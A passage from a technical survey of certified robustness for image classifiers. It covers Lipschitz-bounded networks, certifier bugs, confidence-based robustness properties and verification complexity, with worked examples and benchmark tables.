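| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training, 2021 | – | No | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo, 2021 | – | No | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
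| ImageNet | BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The ordinary network in the first row is small. Salvatore and colleagues tested another that reached 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The largest LipNeXt comes within about two points of that, though its training used artificial images. The gap is much wider on ImageNet, where unconstrained classifiers now routinely exceed 80%.

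These radii are small. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally, an L2 radius of 36/255 allows each to change by only 0.65 of one brightness step. Certified accuracy also falls quickly as the radius grows. The largest LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 55.8% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255. For ε = 1 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network with 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet.

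These figures are also not comparable with certified accuracies for L∞, such as the 66.04% for CNN-7 at ε = 2/255. That L∞ ball reaches an L2 distance of 0.43, three times the L2 radius in the table, but the L2 ball lets a single input value change by 36/255 instead of 2/255. Leino and colleagues found that the product bound is loose for L∞, where other certification methods already work well. Most of the competition's image benchmarks use L∞, so the best results for Lipschitz-bounded networks, which are for L2, concern a different property from the one most verifiers check.

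Much of the recent progress comes from larger networks and more training data. With about the same number of parameters, LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 0.6 points higher than BRONet's at 36/255, but 3.4 points higher at 108/255. Without artificial images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raises certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowers it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, trained without artificial images, beats the BRONet trained with them by only half a point, with 23 times as many parameters. Adding artificial images may improve LipNeXt's result.

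### Does a small K have to cost accuracy?

Leino and colleagues prove that a small K need not prevent a network from representing a good classifier for any fixed set of data points. If some classifier is robust at radius ε on all the points, those with different classes must lie more than 2ε apart. One can then define a score that grows in proportion to the distance from a boundary halfway between the classes. This score classifies every point as the original classifier does, its slope is the same everywhere, and its global constant certifies all the points at ε. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function, or that the function will classify new images correctly.

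Whether a particular design can represent the function is a separate problem that depends partly on the activation. For example, the absolute value |x| has K = 1, but the usual ReLU construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two layers that each have an L2 norm of √2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 gives |x|/2. An activation that sorts pairs of numbers avoids this loss. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts the larger one first, and the last layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2. The result is |x|, and every step has Lipschitz constant 1.

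Brau and colleagues report that Anil, Lucas and Grosse turned this idea into a general theorem that norm-constrained networks with sorting activations can approximate any Lipschitz function as closely as desired. The proof is for L∞ and does not immediately carry over to L2. More recently, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb showed that ReLU also suffices in residual networks, where a layer adds its result to its own input. For instance, such a layer can compute x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Both theorems cover functions with a single output, while a classifier has one score per class.

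So the theory doesn't explain the missing accuracy as an unavoidable result of a small K, though it doesn't fully cover the networks used in practice. The amount of training data may explain more of it. Brau and colleagues cite measurements by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. The gains from artificial images in the table also suggest this.

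### Attention has no global bound

Transformers are harder to handle this way because their central operation, attention, is not Lipschitz. Attention replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, and it computes the weights from the same items. In the simplest case, the sequence is two numbers, a and b, and all the learned weights are 1. The new value of a is then an average of a and b with weights proportional to exp(a²) and exp(ab). At a = 0, the slope of this average with respect to a is 1/2 + b²/4. This slope grows without limit as b increases, from 25.5 at b = 10 to about 2,500 at b = 100, so no K works for all inputs.

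Pixel values have a limited range, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on images, but the constant can be very large. Some researchers have replaced the product ab with a negative squared distance. This makes the layer Lipschitz, but its bound gets worse for longer sequences. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks. LipNeXt uses other ideas from transformers but not attention.

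Randomised smoothing gets round the problem by making a Lipschitz function out of any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. Brau and colleagues show how its guarantee follows from the margin certificate. Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If p is the share of votes for a class, Φ⁻¹(p) has an L2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the classifier. The difference between two classes therefore has a constant of at most 2/σ, and the safe radius is

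(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Computing the exact vote shares would take infinitely many samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and certifying each image requires many runs of the network. In Leino and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, smoothing certified 64.2% of images at a radius of 36/255 and GloRo certified 58.4%, but smoothing took more than ten hours to certify the test set.

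### Certifiers that certify too much

The margin certificate can be wrong if the program that computes K has a bug. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, with no robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last, which left its answers unchanged. Because of a bug, GloRo's published code then computed a K that was far too small. It counted 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

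They also found that the code certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every ε. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such an output. Both errors are ordinary bugs, but the code's method for computing a layer's norm has a deeper weakness. This method, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a vector by WᵀW and measures how much W stretches the result. It approaches the norm from below, so stopping early makes K too small and the certified radius too large. Leino and colleagues note that underestimates do little harm during training, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

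Gram iteration computes upper bounds that approach the norm. It replaces the matrix W with WᵀW, repeats this several times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further square roots to undo the squaring. For the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose norm is 2, the successive bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. Power iteration gives 1.581, 1.955 and 1.997 when it starts from the vector (1, 1), but stays at 1 when it starts from (0, 1).

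Tobler and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code, to write a certifier that uses Gram iteration. Assuming a few standard facts about matrices, they proved that the program never certifies a non-robust output. On a GloRo-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, it certified nearly as many test images as GloRo's own code (95.74% versus 95.76%). On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.141, it reached a certified accuracy of only 35.95%, mainly because it accepts only simple dense ReLU networks, and the one they used had an accuracy of 57.7%.

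The program does its own calculations with exact fractions, but its proof still assumes that the network computes with real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether the Lipschitz bound is loose enough to absorb the network's rounding errors. It nearly is for normally trained networks, where Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the usual radii. An attacker who controls the weights can cause false certificates at larger radii. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled this in the output layer, which greatly amplifies the rounding errors. The network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 test images at ε = 0.3, but at least 24 of those certificates were false.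 Similar changes to the CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370 false certificates.

A larger K can't fix this, because rounding may change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's certifier therefore keeps the margin's constant for real arithmetic and requires the margin to exceed

K · ε + E₀ + E₁,

where E₀ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the given input and E₁ bounds it everywhere in the ball. The new program rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. On MNIST, it lowers certified accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, although measurements from a more precise run of the network before deployment can bring it back to 27.52%. The loss is large there because the rounding bound grows with the length of the whole input vector, which for CIFAR-10 is about 200 times ε.

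Murray also replaced most of the exact fractions with 64-bit arithmetic and a bound on its error. This cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 network's norms from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics but not the Python program that implements it. The program certifies nothing when the networks run with 16-bit numbers. It also accepts only dense ReLU networks, so it can't check BRONet or LipNeXt. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern that, because LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format, the validity of its K depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as in certification.

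## The case for keeping confidence high: strong classification robustness

A network can satisfy classification robustness while its winning class is barely ahead. Strong classification robustness (SCR) also requires the network to stay confident. A network satisfies SCR(ε, η) at x₀ if, for every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε,

confidence in c at x > η,

where c is the true class of x₀ and confidence means the softmax probability. The threshold η should be at least 0.5. No other class can then have a higher confidence, so SCR implies CR. With η = 0.4, the true class could have a confidence of 0.45 and still lose to a class with 0.55.

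In the running example, suppose A is the true class. Within the ball of radius 0.25, its score is lowest where x1 = 0.75. The margin there is 0.3 and the confidence in A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)), or about 0.574. SCR therefore holds for η = 0.52 and fails for η = 0.6, although the network classifies every input in the ball as A. A confidence of 0.6 requires a margin of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.405, so every input in the ball with x1 below about 0.80 is a counterexample. Raising η has the same effect here as moving the class boundary closer to (1, 0). The class stays fixed up to a radius of 0.4, but the confidence stays above 0.52 only up to 0.36, and above 0.6 only up to about 0.20.

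### A condition that training can use

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* gave SCR its name, but the condition comes from *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović et al., 2019), a system for training networks with logical constraints. DL2 translates each constraint into a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. Gradient-based training adjusts the weights based on how small changes to them would affect the loss. Confidence changes smoothly with the weights, so it suits this kind of training better than the argmax, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the predicted class the same.

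DL2 builds its losses from four rules:

| Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| a ≠ b | A positive constant if a = b, otherwise 0 |
| P and Q | Loss of P + loss of Q |
| P or Q | Loss of P × loss of Q |

A strict inequality a < b becomes "a ≤ b and a ≠ b". DL2 has no rule for "not" because it first rewrites the constraint without it. For example, "not a ≤ b" becomes b < a. No loss is negative, so a sum is 0 only if both parts are 0, and a product is 0 if either part is. The loss of the whole constraint is therefore 0 exactly when the constraint holds.

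Fischer and colleagues turn "or" into a training loss by multiplying the losses for the two alternatives. For example, CIFAR-100 has several classes of people, and one of their constraints requires the total probability p of these classes to be either very low or very high, say below 0.05 or above 0.95. At p = 0.3, the loss is (0.3 − 0.05) × (0.95 − 0.3), or about 0.16. It falls to 0 as p approaches either limit. Training with such constraints on 20 groups of classes, using many unlabelled images, raised accuracy from 45.2% to 47.4%.

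For SCR, the loss at an input is max(η − confidence, 0), leaving aside the penalty for exact equality. In the running example with η = 0.6, the loss at x1 = 0.75 is 0.6 − 0.574 = 0.026. Raising A's score there by 0.1 would reduce the loss to about 0.001. As in adversarial training, an attack searches the ball for an input that violates the constraint, and training reduces the loss at that input together with the usual loss for accuracy. Fischer and colleagues keep the attack inside the ball by moving any input that leaves it back to the nearest point in the ball. Adding the distance to the loss instead works less well, because the distance and the other terms can differ so much in size that the optimiser reduces only one of them.

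For numerical stability, Fischer and colleagues write the constraint with the logarithm of the probability, and they list a threshold of 0.52. The logarithm of a probability is never above 0, so no network could satisfy the constraint as written. Casadio and colleagues apply the 0.52 threshold to the probability itself, a reasonable reading that has become the usual example.

Their further claim that DL2 can't express CR, because argmax is not differentiable, is too strong. DL2's query language rewrites "the class of x is c" as a list of comparisons, one for each other class, and every comparison has a loss. Fischer and colleagues train with such comparisons, for example by requiring a picture of a car to score higher for "truck" than for "dog". So someone who knows the label can train for CR directly. In the running example the loss would be max(yB − yA, 0), which has a useful gradient wherever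 B is ahead. But this loss drops to 0 once A takes the lead, whereas the SCR loss stays positive until the confidence reaches η. This difference is a better argument for SCR than the claim that CR has no loss.

DL2 is one of several differentiable logics, which turn logical formulas into functions with gradients. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) compare these logics using a proof assistant in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*. Fuzzy logics give each formula a truth value between 0 and 1. A logic called STL allows any real number as a truth value and treats positive ones as true. Of the logics they compare, only DL2 has explicit rules for comparing numbers, which robustness properties need.

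The choice of logic affects what training can improve. In Gödel's fuzzy logic, the value of "P and Q" is the smaller of the two values, so improving the larger one has no effect. DL2 adds the losses of the two parts, so improving either one lowers the total, a property called shadow-lifting. However, writing the same requirement twice doubles its loss. Affeldt and colleagues cite a proof that no version of "and" can have shadow-lifting, be associative, and give "P and P" the same value as P. They also think experiments alone can't settle which logic is best.

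### Collapses in confidence, and confident mistakes

The other argument for SCR, which doesn't involve training, is that a collapse in confidence is a fault in itself. Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025) take this view in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*. One of their CIFAR-10 networks recognises a ship with 96.17% confidence. After a change of at most 16/255 to each colour value, it still classifies the image as a ship, but with 22.21% confidence. CR allows this drop. Standard robustness might rule it out, but it would also rule out an equally large rise in confidence, which SCR allows.

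Afzal and colleagues define three properties that take confidence into account:

- **Relaxed robustness** ignores unconfident mistakes. Every input in the ball must either get the same class as x₀ or get its new class with a confidence below τ.
- **Strong robustness** applies only if the confidence at x₀ is at least τ₁. Every input in the ball must then get the same class with a confidence above a lower threshold, τ₂.
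- **Smoothness** requires the confidence in the original class to stay within τ of its value at x₀, in both directions.

In the running example, relaxed robustness holds for any τ because the class never changes. The confidence in A is 0.690 at the centre and ranges from 0.574 to 0.786, so smoothness holds for a limit of 12 percentage points but not for 10. Afzal and colleagues describe smoothness as a simplified form of Lipschitz robustness. Smoothness is closer to standard robustness than Lipschitz robustness is, because its limit doesn't depend on how far the input has moved.

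The case for relaxed robustness is that a classifier with more than one answer has to change its answer somewhere. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) argue that confidence should be low near such a boundary, and that only confident answers need to withstand small changes in the input. They apply this idea to all pairs of nearby inputs instead of to inputs in a ball around each data point.

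The meaning of "strong" varies between these papers. Casadio and colleagues use the true class, while Afzal and colleagues use the class that the network assigns to x₀ and exempt images with confidence below τ₁. Because Afzal and colleagues also explicitly require the class to stay the same, they can set τ₂ below 50%. In the experiments of Casadio and colleagues, the networks end by limiting each score to between −100 and 100, because the solver Marabou can't handle softmax. A threshold of 0.52 is much weaker on such a score than on a confidence. In the running example, B's score is always 1.2 and would pass, although the network never predicts B in the ball.

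### Replacing softmax with a gap between scores

Softmax contains exponentials, while most verifiers work with linear conditions. Afzal and colleagues therefore replace the confidence with the gap g between the score of class c and the highest other score. Dividing the softmax formula through by exp(y_c) gives

confidence in c = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(yᵢ − y_c) over all other classes i).

The closest rival contributes exactly exp(−g) to the sum, and no other class contributes more. With m classes, the confidence therefore lies between

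1 / (1 + (m − 1)·exp(−g)) and 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

The confidence reaches the lower limit if all the rivals are tied and approaches the upper one if all but one are far behind. To prove SCR, a verifier can check that the gap stays above the value at which the lower limit equals η. For ten classes and η = 0.52, that value is ln(9 × 0.52/0.48), or about 2.28. If the gap exceeds 2.28 throughout the ball, SCR holds. Otherwise, the confidence is at most 90.7% at some input in the ball, but it may still be well above 52% there.

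The test becomes less informative as the number of classes grows:

| Classes | Gap that guarantees 52% confidence | Highest possible confidence at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 52.0% |
| 10 | 2.28 | 90.7% |
| 43 | 3.82 | 97.8% |
| 1,000 | 6.99 | 99.9% |

A proof is reliable in every row, but a reported violation may be a false alarm. The verifier returns an actual input, so one can check the violation by computing softmax there. If the confidence is above η, the property remains undecided.

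For relaxed robustness at τ = 80%, a confident mistake needs a gap of at least ln 4, about 1.39, so the property holds if no wrong class ever leads by that much. But with ten classes, a wrong answer with that gap could have only 30.8% confidence.

Athavale and colleagues had already used the same two limits. They write them with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and approximate it with 35 straight segments, which Marabou can handle. Their bound on the error for n classes is (n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)², plus a small term for the segments. The first term is 0 for two classes, as in their credit risk network, but 0.5 for ten. It is that large because, with ten classes and a gap of 1.1, the confidence can be anything from about 25% to about 75%.

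Tighter approximations have to use more than the single gap. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives curved upper and lower bounds on softmax that are tighter than earlier linear ones. These bounds suit verifiers based on convex optimisation, and the paper applies them to transformers, which also use softmax inside the network.

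### Letting existing verifiers check the result

Even without softmax, some of these conditions are awkward for verifiers, which work best when the output condition is a list of comparisons joined only by "and" or only by "or". A counterexample to relaxed robustness mixes the two, because some wrong class has to outscore every other class by the required gap. Afzal and colleagues extend the network with a few layers that evaluate the whole condition, so the verifier only has to bound one number.

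The basic step uses the fact that a sum of ReLUs is 0 if all their inputs are at most 0, and positive otherwise. For SCR with η = 0.6 in the running example, one extra unit is enough:

ReLU(yB + 0.405 − yA).

The unit outputs about 0.105 at x1 = 0.75, so the property is violated there. For η = 0.52, the constant is 0.08 and the unit outputs 0 throughout the ball, so the property holds.

A sum of 0 means true for an "and" but false for an "or", so where a formula nests one inside the other, the added layers subtract the sum from a constant before passing it on. This requires a small tolerance, which Afzal and colleagues set to 0.0001. The tolerance doesn't affect the soundness of proofs, but a reported counterexample may violate the linear conditions by up to twice that amount. On MNIST networks, Marabou did better with the added layers than with the same conditions given directly, and α,β-CROWN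 with the added layers did better still.

### Results by threshold

Afzal and colleagues took their networks and images from past editions of the verification competition. They had 90 network-ball pairs for MNIST, 305 for CIFAR-10, 45 for traffic signs and 18 for ImageNet. They report 8,870 benchmarks in total, apparently because they count each pair once per property and threshold.

They compared CR with relaxed robustness at thresholds of 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%. Overall, higher thresholds led to more proofs, fewer counterexamples and fewer timeouts. The only ImageNet query with a counterexample to CR timed out at 60% and 80%, and was proved at 90% and 95%. The 11 ImageNet queries that timed out for CR also timed out at every threshold.

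The traffic sign networks did not benefit. Even at a threshold of 98%, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 42 of the 45 pairs and timed out on the other three. These counterexamples were not the borderline cases that relaxed robustness is meant to allow. In one, a change of at most 5/255 changed the predicted speed limit from 80 km/h to 120 km/h, with a confidence of 99.99%.

For strong robustness, Afzal and colleagues set τ₁ to 57.5%, the average confidence on the unaltered images, and τ₂ to 30%, 35% or 40%. The number of counterexamples on CIFAR-10 rose with τ₂. Some of the reported violations may be false alarms, because with ten classes, an output that misses the gap for 40% can still have up to 85.7% confidence. All the MNIST pairs passed trivially, since none of the images reached 57.5%. When τ₁ was lowered to 22%, every non-exempt pair failed for τ₂ = 17% and 20%.

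These low MNIST confidences are probably an artefact. Two published examples, both correctly classified, have confidences of 23.18% and 23.56%. Softmax gives a class 23.2% confidence when its score is 1 and the other nine scores are 0, so the networks may have learned to output ones and zeros rather than ordinary scores.

Almost 99% of the MNIST and traffic sign pairs failed the smoothness check. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the networks are highly unsmooth, but this does not follow for MNIST. If an image starts at 23% confidence and may vary by 25 points, its upper limit is 48%. The corresponding gap is then about −0.08, and the check reports a violation wherever the original class leads by at least that much. The unaltered image already meets this condition, so the check fails whatever the network does nearby. The traffic sign result is more credible, because those networks do switch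 from one very confident answer to another.

### Labels and ambiguous images

Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding SCR where possible. Their objections to CR as a training target also apply to SCR. Using the true label mixes accuracy with robustness, and using the network's own class requires the argmax. But we can compute the network's class at x₀ before each training step and treat it as a fixed label during that step, so it doesn't have to be part of the gradient. Verification is simpler because the network doesn't change, and Afzal and colleagues use the network's own class there without difficulty.

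Ambiguous images are a more serious problem. If a network classifies the unclear digit as a 7 with 51% confidence and η = 0.52, SCR fails at the image itself. It therefore fails for every ε, even if the output is constant throughout the ball. Training for SCR would push the network to be more certain about a digit that may really be unclear.

The threshold τ₁ in strong robustness removes this problem by exempting images on which the network is already unsure. But a network can then pass by never being confident, as the MNIST results show. Results therefore need to include the share of exempt images alongside the share proved robust.

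Another reply is to accept more than one answer. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) consider satellite images where a road crosses farmland, so that "highway" and "annual crop" are both reasonable. Top-k robustness requires the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same throughout the ball. It is not a weaker version of CR. If the scores are 5, 3 and 2.9, a small change may keep the same class in first place but swap the other two, which changes the top two. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define relaxed top-K robustness, which requires the set to stay the same for some k from 1 to K. CR is the case K = 1. Affinity robustness adds the requirement that all the classes in the set belong to a group that the user allows the network to confuse.

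Their formula is slightly weaker than their explanation, because it lets k depend on the input. The explanation and the certification method require one k for the whole ball. Suppose K = 2 and the original order is A, B, C. One nearby input gives B, A, C, which preserves the top two, and another gives A, C, B, which preserves the winner. The formula holds, with k = 2 for the first input and k = 1 for the second, but neither value works for both. Afzal and colleagues' encoding follows the formula, so it checks the weaker property.

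Leino and Fredrikson trained versions of GloRo Nets for these properties and certified them at an L2 radius of 0.141. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten classes, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 74.9%, and the relaxed version with K = 3 had 90.8%. On CIFAR-100, the standard network had 28.1%, and the relaxed version with K = 5 had 36.0%. These comparisons favor the relaxed networks, because their predictions count as correct if the true label is anywhere in the certified set. But the sets were often sensible, since 78% of those on CIFAR-100 lay within one of the dataset's 20 groups of related classes, although training had not used the groups.

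Afzal and colleagues checked the same properties on existing MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with k and K equal to 2:

| Property | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 71.65% | 15.7% | 12.66% |
| Top-k | 54.49% | 13.39% | 32.12% |
| Relaxed top-K | 58.48% | 9.37% | 32.15% |
| Affinity | 58.99% | 11.39% | 29.62% |

Any pair that satisfies CR also satisfies relaxed top-K robustness, so at least 71.65% of pairs must satisfy it. The figure in the table is lower because of timeouts. A verifier would do better to try CR first and check the relaxed property only if that fails.

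### What a confidence of 60% means

Softmax confidence may be poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how often the network is right. If so, a confidence threshold of 60% doesn't guarantee a 60% chance of a correct answer. The traffic sign networks were wrong with 99.99% confidence, and the MNIST networks were right with 23% confidence.

The confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying both scores in the running example by ten raises the lowest confidence in the ball from 0.574 to 0.953, so SCR now holds for η = 0.9, even though the class boundaries haven't moved. Training can thus reduce the SCR loss partly by enlarging the scores, and two networks that satisfy SCR at the same η may differ greatly in the distance from an input to the nearest misclassified point.

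Part of the guarantee holds even if the network is badly calibrated. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so SCR with η of at least 0.5 still ensures that the class stays fixed. The threshold also has a clear meaning if a system acts on it. Suppose a hospital lets a network decide only when its confidence exceeds 60%, and sends all other cases to a doctor. If SCR holds with η = 0.6, small changes to an image can't cause an unnecessary referral. If relaxed robustness holds with τ = 60%, any change of class within the ball leads to a referral. Neither guarantee depends on calibration, and relaxed robustness matters more for this purpose.

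If the confidence has to work as a probability, one can divide all the scores by a constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a separate set of images. This leaves the predicted classes unchanged and makes η easier to interpret. But confidence then matches accuracy only on average over ordinary images, while a verifier searches for the worst input in a ball, where the confidence may still be misleading.

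## Which property implies which, and how hard each is to check

LR(ε, K) implies SR(ε, εK), and SCR(ε, η) implies CR when η is at least 0.5, but not for lower thresholds. Both implications follow directly from the definitions.

CR implies only a weak form of SCR. The top class among m always has a confidence above 1/m, so with ten classes CR guarantees a confidence above 0.1. With two classes, CR is the same property as SCR with η = 0.5.

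### SR without LR

Every ReLU network satisfies LR for some constant K. It computes a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces (*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*), and the slope of the steepest piece is a valid K. The claim in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* that some models satisfy SR but satisfy LR for no constant is therefore false for ReLU networks. The paper's argument is that, for any fixed constant, one can choose an input close enough to the centre to violate the limit.

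A weaker claim is true: for any K fixed in advance, some ReLU network satisfies SR but not LR with that K. An example is the ramp

r(x) = ReLU(sx) − ReLU(sx − δ).

The ramp's output is 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope s, and stays at δ from x = δ/s onwards. It never differs from r(0) by more than δ, so SR(ε, δ) holds at 0 for every ε. With δ = 0.5 and s = 100, the ramp reaches 0.5 at x = 0.005, where LR with K = 2 allows a change of only 0.01. For any larger K, a steep enough ramp violates LR, but each ramp satisfies LR with K equal to its slope. Proving the original claim requires a function that no ReLU network computes, such as one with a jump, or √|x|, whose slope grows without limit near 0.

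LR(ε, K) holds exactly when SR(r, Kr) holds for every radius r up to ε. A solver that handles only SR can therefore check LR approximately, by proving SR(r, Kr) for r = ε, ε/2, ε/4 and so on. An input at a distance between r/2 and r from the centre then changes the output by at most Kr, which is at most 2K times that distance. So the LR inequality holds with constant 2K everywhere within ε of the centre except very near it, where the network is usually a single linear piece whose slope is easy to compute.

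### SR and CR

Neither SR nor CR implies the other, as the unclear digit from Casadio and colleagues shows. If SR allows each confidence to change by at most δ = 0.1, the rise from 51% to 91% violates only SR, and the fall from 51% to 49% violates only CR.

Some implications hold between SR and LR on one side and CR and SCR on the other, depending on how δ compares with the margin. Casadio and colleagues conclude instead that the two sides are related only in that they agree on high-confidence images. That agreement is partial, because if the confidence falls from 85% to 55%, CR still holds but SR with δ = 0.1 fails.

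Let M be the margin at x₀, and suppose SR limits the change in the scores to at most δ in the L∞ norm. The winning score can then fall by at most δ and a rival's score can rise by at most δ, so the margin stays at or above M − 2δ. If 2δ is less than M, SR implies CR for the class the network predicts at x₀. Otherwise, SR alone can't prove CR, because a rival's score could reach the winning score.

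In the running example, M is 0.8 and the smallest valid δ for the ball of radius 0.25 is 0.5. Since 2δ is 1, which is greater than M, this argument doesn't prove CR, although CR holds. Limiting the change in each score separately, to 0.5 for A and 0 for B, would prove it, because the two limits add up to less than M. Replacing δ with Kε gives the margin certificate for networks with a known Lipschitz constant K.

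SR and SCR are also related if SR limits the change in the confidences. If the confidence in the true class starts at p, SR implies SCR for every η below p − δ. Conversely, SCR implies SR with δ = 1 − η, because the true class's confidence stays between η and 1 and every other confidence stays between 0 and 1 − η. This allows a change of 0.48 for η = 0.52, but only 0.05 for η = 0.95. SCR doesn't limit the scores before softmax, which could all rise by 1,000 without changing the confidences.

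### When the right class changes inside the ball

CR and SCR make sense only if no true class boundary crosses the ball. If one does, any network that satisfies CR misclassifies some points in the ball. SR and LR aren't defined in terms of classes, so they avoid this problem as long as the correct output changes gradually across the boundary.

Casadio and colleagues consider the assumption "usually valid" because most datasets assign each input a single label rather than a set of probabilities. But for data near a boundary, they warn that CR and SCR may be logically inconsistent and recommend avoiding both. They list SR and LR, but not CR and SCR, as desirable over the whole input space.

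Wurm gives a mathematical reason not to require CR on every input. On any path between two inputs that a continuous network classifies differently, there is a point where classes tie for the highest score. A tie violates the strict version of CR, so a continuous network that predicts more than one class can't satisfy it everywhere. Even if ties are allowed, a strip of tied inputs has to separate the classes, and Wurm points out that ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. Wurm gives the strip's width as ε, but it has to be at least 2ε, because a single ε-ball could reach both sides of a narrower strip.

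However, this is a weak reason to avoid CR at chosen data points, where the assumption only has to hold within ε of each point. In verification, an ambiguous image adds one misleading failure to the count, while in training it pushes the network to give a definite answer where there may be none. The training problem could arise with Fashion MNIST, one of the datasets Casadio and colleagues use, which has separate classes for shirts, T-shirts, pullovers and coats.

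SR also assumes that the right output doesn't change abruptly. Suppose a bank's rule is to approve applicants whose income is above a threshold. The right output jumps at the threshold, so a network that follows the rule exactly violates SR there for any small δ, and also violates CR.

### The worst case is the same

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer has one. An NP-complete or co-NP-complete problem is in its class and at least as hard as every other problem in that class. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether a property holds for every input is co-NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for either would prove that P = NP. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN certify that a property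 holds for every input.

Wurm proves that checking CR, SR and LR is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks with L∞ distance. All three are in co-NP because a counterexample to any of them has a short certificate, which lists the active ReLUs and the output condition that fails. If a network has no non-linear activations, there are no ReLU states to guess, so checking each property takes polynomial time.

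Wurm also shows how to turn SR queries into CR queries and back by adding layers. To check SR with a CR verifier, one builds a network with the outputs

N(x)ᵢ − N(x₀)ᵢ and N(x₀)ᵢ − N(x)ᵢ for every i, and the constant δ.

The constant δ has the highest score throughout the ball exactly when no output of N moves by more than δ. In the running example, the five outputs are 2·x1 − 2, 0, 2 − 2·x1, 0 and δ. With δ = 0.6, the constant is always the highest, so SR holds. With δ = 0.4, the first output is higher at (1.25, 0), where it equals 0.5. With δ = 0.5, the two tie at that point, so the conversion needs the version of CR that accepts ties. Wurm computes N(x₀) with a second copy of the network, which works for any activation function. For a ReLU network, one can run N once on x₀ and insert the resulting values.

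For the opposite conversion, the added layers compute the sum of ReLU(N(x)ᵢ − N(x)_c) over all classes i. This sum is 0 exactly where no class outscores c, so CR holds if the sum is 0 at x₀ and satisfies SR with δ = 0. In the running example, the sum is ReLU(1.2 − 2·x1), which is 0 throughout the ball. These conversions do not contradict the counterexamples above, which compare two properties of the same network, because a conversion changes the network.

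### Where the hardness comes from

For LR, Wurm uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The network has one input per variable, with 0 for false, 1 for true and 1/2 for undecided. Its output is the sum of n values between 0 and 1, one for each clause. The output is 0 when every input is 1/2. At a distance of 1/2 from that point, the output can reach n only if some assignment satisfies every clause. LR with K = 2n − 1 allows a change of only n − 1/2 at that distance, so LR should fail exactly when such an assignment exists.

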